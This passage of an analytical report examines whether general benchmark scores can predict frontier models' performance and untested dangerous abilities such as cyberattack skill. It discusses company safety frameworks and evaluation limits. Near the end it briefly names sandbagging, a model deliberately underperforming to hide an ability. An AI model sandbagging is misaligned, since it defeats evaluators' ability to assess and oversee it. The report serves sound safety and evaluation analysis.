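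Kearns tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time and estimating models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of models on the missing task to estimate how scores on it related to those capabilities, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The mean squared error on the converted scale was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for principal components like those Ruan and colleagues used, and 3.56 for model size alone.

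The new model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference comes from one task, which involves working out when events happened. The evidence is much stronger that other benchmark scores predict performance better than size does, which Ruan and colleagues had also found.

The test shows that capabilities estimated this way can predict how stronger models of roughly the same kind perform, but none of this evidence covers a change to reasoning models. The leaderboard that supplied the data closed in March 2025, and its creators said its benchmarks did not assess models' improving reasoning and agent skills.

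### How many factors there are

Studies disagree widely on the number of dimensions behind benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues found three in models released between June 2021 and January 2023, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their statistical model fitted poorly by the usual standards, probably because they had only 29 AI models. Maimon and colleagues found eight. Other results fall in between or below:

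| Study | Models | Tasks or benchmarks | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5, of which 3 are large |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 2 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The general factor will be strong if the models range from tiny to very large, but more dimensions will appear if they include mathematics and programming specialists. Zeng and Papailiopoulos examined several sets of models, with every model in a set tested on the same benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance was 90% for 42 models on four benchmarks, but 78% for 11 models on seven.

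Kearns may also have found more factors than Krakauer partly because the sample was larger. Random data produce larger factors when there are few models, so a factor must be larger to pass the usual comparison with random data. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second component had a size of 1.49 and needed 1.92 to count. With thousands of models, the threshold would be only slightly above 1, and the same component would pass.

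These studies also used different tasks and methods, so we can't tell from their disagreement how much the choice of models alone matters. The disagreement does show that "the general capability factor" is not a fixed quantity that every study measures. A forecaster who applies a factor from one group of models to a new group needs evidence that it carries over.

### Predicting new models from old ones

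The most direct test would be to fit a prediction formula using only models from before September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and then use it to predict how reasoning models perform. Few published tests come close to this. Krumdick and colleagues divided models at random instead of by date, and left reasoning models out of their main analysis. Ruan and colleagues checked their advance predictions in September 2024, the same month the first reasoning models appeared.

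Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted newer models' scores using older models, but all 27 newer models came out after DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025. The older models therefore already included reasoning models. The typical error was 9.2 points when the researchers gave their method one of a new model's scores, and about half that when they gave it five. This is good evidence that predictions carry over from one reasoning model to the next.

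Another of their experiments came closer to testing predictions across the change in training. They sorted all 84 models by release date and predicted the newest third from either the oldest third or the middle third, using three known scores for each new model. Predictions from the oldest third were worse, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The dataset has 31 non-reasoning models, which probably make up most of the oldest third.

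The change in training may not explain all of the extra error. The newest models are also far stronger than any in the oldest third, and predicting beyond the range of the data is hard even when nothing else changes. Still, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions for a model were more accurate when the data included another model with a very similar pattern of scores, and the first models trained in a new way are the least likely to have one.

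### A lasting factor and a shifting task

The best argument for stability is that studies keep finding a strong general dimension. Burnell and colleagues found mostly positive correlations among their early models. Krakauer found a single significant factor in both of the periods with enough models to test. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, which mix reasoning and non-reasoning models, all 133 benchmarks had positive weights on the main component. They had to fill in more than three quarters of the scores with a formula that itself assumes a few shared dimensions, but 131 of the benchmarks were still positively correlated with the component when only published scores were used.

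This makes it likely that the next generation of models will also have a general factor. If so, a forecast of which of two models from that generation will do better should usually beat chance on a task that resembles the benchmarks. But the relation between capability and score can still change for a particular type of task. Suppose the score on some task is σ(C) for older models and σ(C − 2) for newer ones, where C is the capability score and σ is the logistic function. Within each generation, the more capable model always does better, so the rank correlation is perfect. But an older model with a capability of 1 scores 73%, while a newer one with a capability of 2 scores 50%. A forecast based on the older models would have predicted 88% for the newer one.

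Detecting this shift requires results on the task from both generations, since the factor's return would not reveal it. Those results do not exist for a task nobody has benchmarked, and they are often missing even for well-known benchmarks. Many of the later models in Krakauer's data have no scores on HellaSwag or WinoGrande, two older common-sense tests, because developers stopped reporting them. The early models have no scores on SWE-bench Verified, which did not exist yet.

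## Inferring untested dangerous abilities from a general score

Developers and regulators have to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, sometimes before anyone has tested it for that. A mistake here could do more harm than a wrong forecast about accounting or graphic design, which usually costs somebody money. A general score can inform the judgement in two ways, and evidence good enough for one may be far too weak for the other.

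### Ruling an ability out or assuming it is there

In the rule-out inference, people conclude from a low general score that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In the precautionary inference, they decide because of a high score to treat the model as if it had the ability, at least until someone has tested it.

It is safe to rule out a dangerous ability based on a low general score only if no low-scoring model is much better at the dangerous task than its score would predict. A high correlation describes the typical model, but a single exception could be enough to cause a disaster. Specialized models are the obvious concern, since one trained only on genetic sequences would fail most general benchmarks but might still help design a pathogen.

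The precautionary inference needs much less evidence. The chance that the model has the ability only has to be high enough to justify the drawbacks of acting, which can be true even if the model probably lacks the ability.

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. A developer that wrongly assumes a model has a dangerous ability pays for tests and safeguards it didn't need, while one that wrongly rules the ability out may release a dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

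Those safeguards can be burdensome. Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety checks on GPT-6 Astra can interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

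Testing for a dangerous ability often costs much less than wrongly assuming that a model has it or lacks it. Suppose a round of tests costs $1 million, and releasing a model with an undetected ability has one chance in 1,000 of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss from missing the ability is then $100 million. If the tests would reliably catch it, they are worth running whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 1%. A general score can easily be enough to suggest a chance above 1%, but showing that the chance is below 1% is much harder.

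### How large the surprises can be

A simple calculation shows how often a model will do much better than its forecast. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s, the chance that a model beats its forecast by at least d is

1 − Φ(d/s)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Both d and s are measured in standard deviations of the models' scores on the target test.

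In Zhu's held-out test, the typical error was 0.474 standard deviations. About 1.7% of models would therefore beat their forecast by at least one standard deviation, which is 2.11 times the typical error. If the general score explained only 40% of the variance, the typical error would be √0.6, or 0.775, and 9.8% of models would beat their forecast by that margin.

The 40% is an assumption, but it is probably closer to the truth for an untested ability. Zhu's formula used other models' results on the target benchmark, and its inputs included benchmarks of similar work. Zhu notes that a benchmark for something the existing tests don't represent would need to be checked against evidence from outside those tests. Nobody has such evidence for an untested ability.

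These chances are for one model and one ability, while a developer has to worry about many abilities at once. If the errors for ten abilities were independent, the chance of at least one large surprise would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is the chance for each ability:

| | Error of 0.474 | Error of 0.775 |
|---|---|---|
| One ability beats its forecast by one standard deviation | 1.7% | 9.8% |
| At least one of ten abilities does | 16% | 65% |
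| Gap below the danger level needed for a 1% risk on one ability | 1.10 | 1.80 |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that is surprisingly good at finding software flaws may also be surprisingly good at exploiting them, which would make the chance of at least one surprise smaller than the table suggests. The expected number of surprises is about five either way, given five models, ten abilities and a 9.8% chance for each pairing of model and ability.

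The last row of the table shows how far below the danger level a forecast has to be before the risk falls to 1%. The general score has to be even further below, because a fall in the score lowers the forecast by less when the correlation is weaker. With Zhu's figures, the score would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations below the point at which the forecast reaches the danger level, or about 2.8 if the score explains 40% of the variance. If the average model's forecast were exactly at the danger level, a developer could rule out the ability for about one model in ten using Zhu's figures, but for only about one in 450 using the 40% figure.

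Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the forecaster knows which general score corresponds to the danger level. That depends on how hard the dangerous task is for AI models, which is unknown if no model has attempted it. An error in estimating that difficulty would shift every model's forecast in the same direction, and a change in training methods could do the same. Extreme errors may also be more common than a bell curve implies.

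### Compute thresholds and triggers for testing

The crudest general measure in use is the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with both laws, applies to models that meet their definitions.

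Regulators can use training compute before anyone has run a benchmark, and it is hard to manipulate by practising test questions. But Ruan and colleagues found that it predicts performance less well than scores on other benchmarks do. For models above the compute threshold, these laws are precautionary, because developers must assess risks that may turn out to be absent. For models below it, the laws come closer to ruling out danger, although the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

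Companies' safety policies mostly rely on direct tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies and finds that most of their policies define dangerous levels of capability and compare evaluation results with them. Companies use general capability mainly to decide when to run those evaluations.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 requires a new risk analysis when the company publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The requirement has no numerical cut-off, so Anthropic has to judge what counts as significant.

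The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers incremental updates and smaller models derived from larger ones if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Covered models go through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores at which a model may have reached a dangerous level. OpenAI can then order slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

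Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the most explicit use of general scores. The company fully assesses each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release. For later versions, it first checks whether capabilities have changed materially, based on the model's origin, size, input and output types, and "performance on general capability benchmarks". If it finds no material change, it can skip another full assessment.

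This trigger can work as an alarm, but developers can also use it to rule out a danger they haven't tested for. A developer that skips a dangerous-capability test because general scores barely rose is assuming that the dangerous ability barely rose too. Google DeepMind reduces this risk by allowing lighter versions of its danger tests at this stage. It also sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn before a model reaches a dangerous level between full assessments.

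Companies naturally reason from low capability to safety. For example, an older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, allowed the company to keep its lower safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". That is reasonable when direct tests establish the distance, but a general score would be a poor substitute for those tests, as the calculation above shows.

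### A capability index as evidence of faster research

One dangerous ability, speeding up AI research, is an exception because a general score measures its effects directly. If AI systems began to do this, new models should improve faster, and a capability index should rise more steeply.

Anthropic uses this idea in its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if it saw or expected "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and AI's own contribution plausibly explained much of the increase. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one year. The comparison includes the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without significant AI help, which makes a brief spurt less likely to count.

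Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety document published in April 2026, discusses where the model falls on the trend in an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of unofficial notes on the card, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the earlier part of the trend and another to the later part, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. *Section 2*, from the same notes, puts this ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the first line ends and the second begins.

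The result can therefore fall above or below two depending on how the lines are drawn. The index was useful for noticing the faster progress, but only other evidence could explain it. Anthropic traced it to specific advances that human researchers had made without much help from AI, so it would not have met the policy's condition about AI's contribution. Claude Opus 4.7 later scored only about one point above the older trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview.

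Mythos Preview's score on the index was also more uncertain because most of the index's benchmarks were below the model's level of ability.

### How closely hazard tests follow general scores

Early evidence suggested that dangerous knowledge rises with general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with the first principal component of ordinary benchmark scores. Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, correlated strongly with that component.

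WMDP results were easier than most to predict from a general score, because WMDP tests knowledge in the same format as many ordinary benchmarks, and tests that share a format tend to rank models alike. Answering a question about how a virus spreads is also much more like taking a biology exam than growing a virus in a laboratory. The result supports using a general score to predict what a model knows about a hazard, but it is weaker evidence that the score predicts what the model can help someone do.

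Cybersecurity offers newer and more practical evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built an index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, including several from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Most of the fifteen measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the index's trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

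Mythos Preview was also ahead of the general trend, by 5.8 points on Anthropic's internal index. The index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so that lead equals about five months of progress. The two trends cover different sets of models, and both leads are uncertain, but they suggest that a general score would have been a useful warning about this model. Evidence from one model is weaker than a correlation across many models, which Epoch AI's analysis doesn't provide.

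The step up was larger on some individual tests. Cooling Tower, one of the UK institute's simulated networks, requires an agent to carry out a long chain of attacks without human help. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. A forecaster would not have expected this from a five-month lead in general capability.

GPT-6 Astra is a more worrying case because the general score gave almost no warning. The Artificial Analysis index in use at its launch barely separated it from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI's results on three cybersecurity tests were very different:

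| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.2 |
| ExploitBench (flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine) | 78.5% | 70% | 100% |
| ExploitGym (flaws in a wider range of software) | 30.3% | 22.0% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (working out how a program works without its source code) | 55.9% | 12.5% | 88.0% |

Opus 5 had the highest index score of the three and the lowest score on every cybersecurity test. Some of the gap could come from how OpenAI ran the tests. It removed production safeguards from its own models for the exploit tests, while Opus 5, another company's model, may have refused some tasks. But refusals cannot explain the difference between Astra and Sol.

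Familiarity with old software flaws probably doesn't explain it either. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws that became known between June and August 2026. Sol succeeded on 5.5% of it and Astra on 39.0%. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The same two models scored almost equally on LifeSciBench, a life-science benchmark, with 59.9% for Sol and 60.3% for Astra. This is about what the index would suggest. The benchmark measures useful research rather than weapons work, so it is only indirect evidence about biological risk. Still, for the same pair of models, a general score can be a good guide to one field and a very poor guide to another.

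OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, attributes the first warning to internal coding and cybersecurity evaluations and expert assessments, which led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". By Astra's release in September, OpenAI had determined that the model met the Critical threshold. Anyone relying instead on the index before Artificial Analysis revised it could have concluded that Astra needed no new cybersecurity tests.

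### Benchmarks that can still set an upper limit

To show that a model is not dangerous, a developer needs a test that a dangerous model would pass and this one fails. An argument circulated among evaluators in early 2026 that such tests are running out because the leading models now pass almost everything. On this view, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models by mid-2027.

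Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of the tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% interval was 60 hours. The interval was this wide because a model has to fail a good number of long tasks before its limit is clear, and the set contained few tasks that were long enough.

Anthropic faced the same difficulty with its own tests. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the automated evaluations the company had used to rule out automation of entry-level AI research. Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model couldn't fully do that job. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also committed to publishing sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable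 than Opus 4.5, so that its safety case would not depend on those assessments alone.

Evaluators can write harder tests, but doing so is slow and expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, which could easily cost more than $1 million. By the time the tests were ready, new models might already be able to pass them.

The prediction about 2027 may prove too pessimistic. By November 2026, METR had harder tasks that could measure longer horizons. Some cybersecurity benchmarks also leave room for improvement, though less than they seem to. ExploitGym's designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires. If the true figure is 65%, Astra's 42.4% is already about two thirds of the highest possible score. In June, the leading models had nearly mastered every benchmark Epoch AI found for detecting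 flaws in source code, as opposed to exploiting them.

A general score can't replace the missing tests. A model that has reached the top of the danger tests will usually have a high general score too, and a high score is no reason to think that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The remaining option is to assume, as a precaution, that the model has the ability. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. As models reach the top of more tests, companies will have to do this more often or accept weaker evidence of safety.

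### Using a general score as an alarm

The main argument for using general scores as an alarm is that it takes almost no extra work. Evaluators already run general benchmarks on nearly every important model, and they can use the results to decide which models to test further. This matters most for models that would otherwise receive little attention. Google DeepMind, for instance, may also check models behind the frontier for large rises in capability, to see whether they need a full assessment.

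An alarm based on a general score doesn't need to be very accurate if a false alarm leads only to more testing. Suppose five of 100 models have a dangerous ability. An alarm that flags 30 models, including four of those five, is wrong 26 times but saves 70 rounds of testing. It also misses one dangerous model, so the absence of an alarm shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

Developers can reduce misses by using more than one trigger for danger tests. A new training method, a large gain on any single benchmark or access to new tools could each prompt a test, even if the average score hardly moved. Astra's gains on coding and computer-use benchmarks would have prompted a danger test.

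Direct tests also have limits, and the most common is that evaluators fail to get a model's best performance. OpenAI regards the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find better ways to use the model. A different harness greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and a similar improvement on a danger test could turn a reassuring result into an alarming one. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts.

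Testing a model only a few times can also give false reassurance. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a simulated attack would fail 10 out of 10 attempts about 35% of the time. An attacker who could try 30 times with that model would have a 96% chance of at least one success.

Evaluators may also test the wrong version. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much better. Some observers had concluded from tests of the early version that Anthropic was exaggerating. A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI's framework calls this "sandbagging" and suggests overcoming it with better testing methods or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

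For some dangers, developers have no adequate direct test. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also thinks that monitoring a model after release often deals with harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, better than testing it beforehand. In such cases, a general score may be one of the few figures available before release, but no one can check how well it predicts the dangerous ability.
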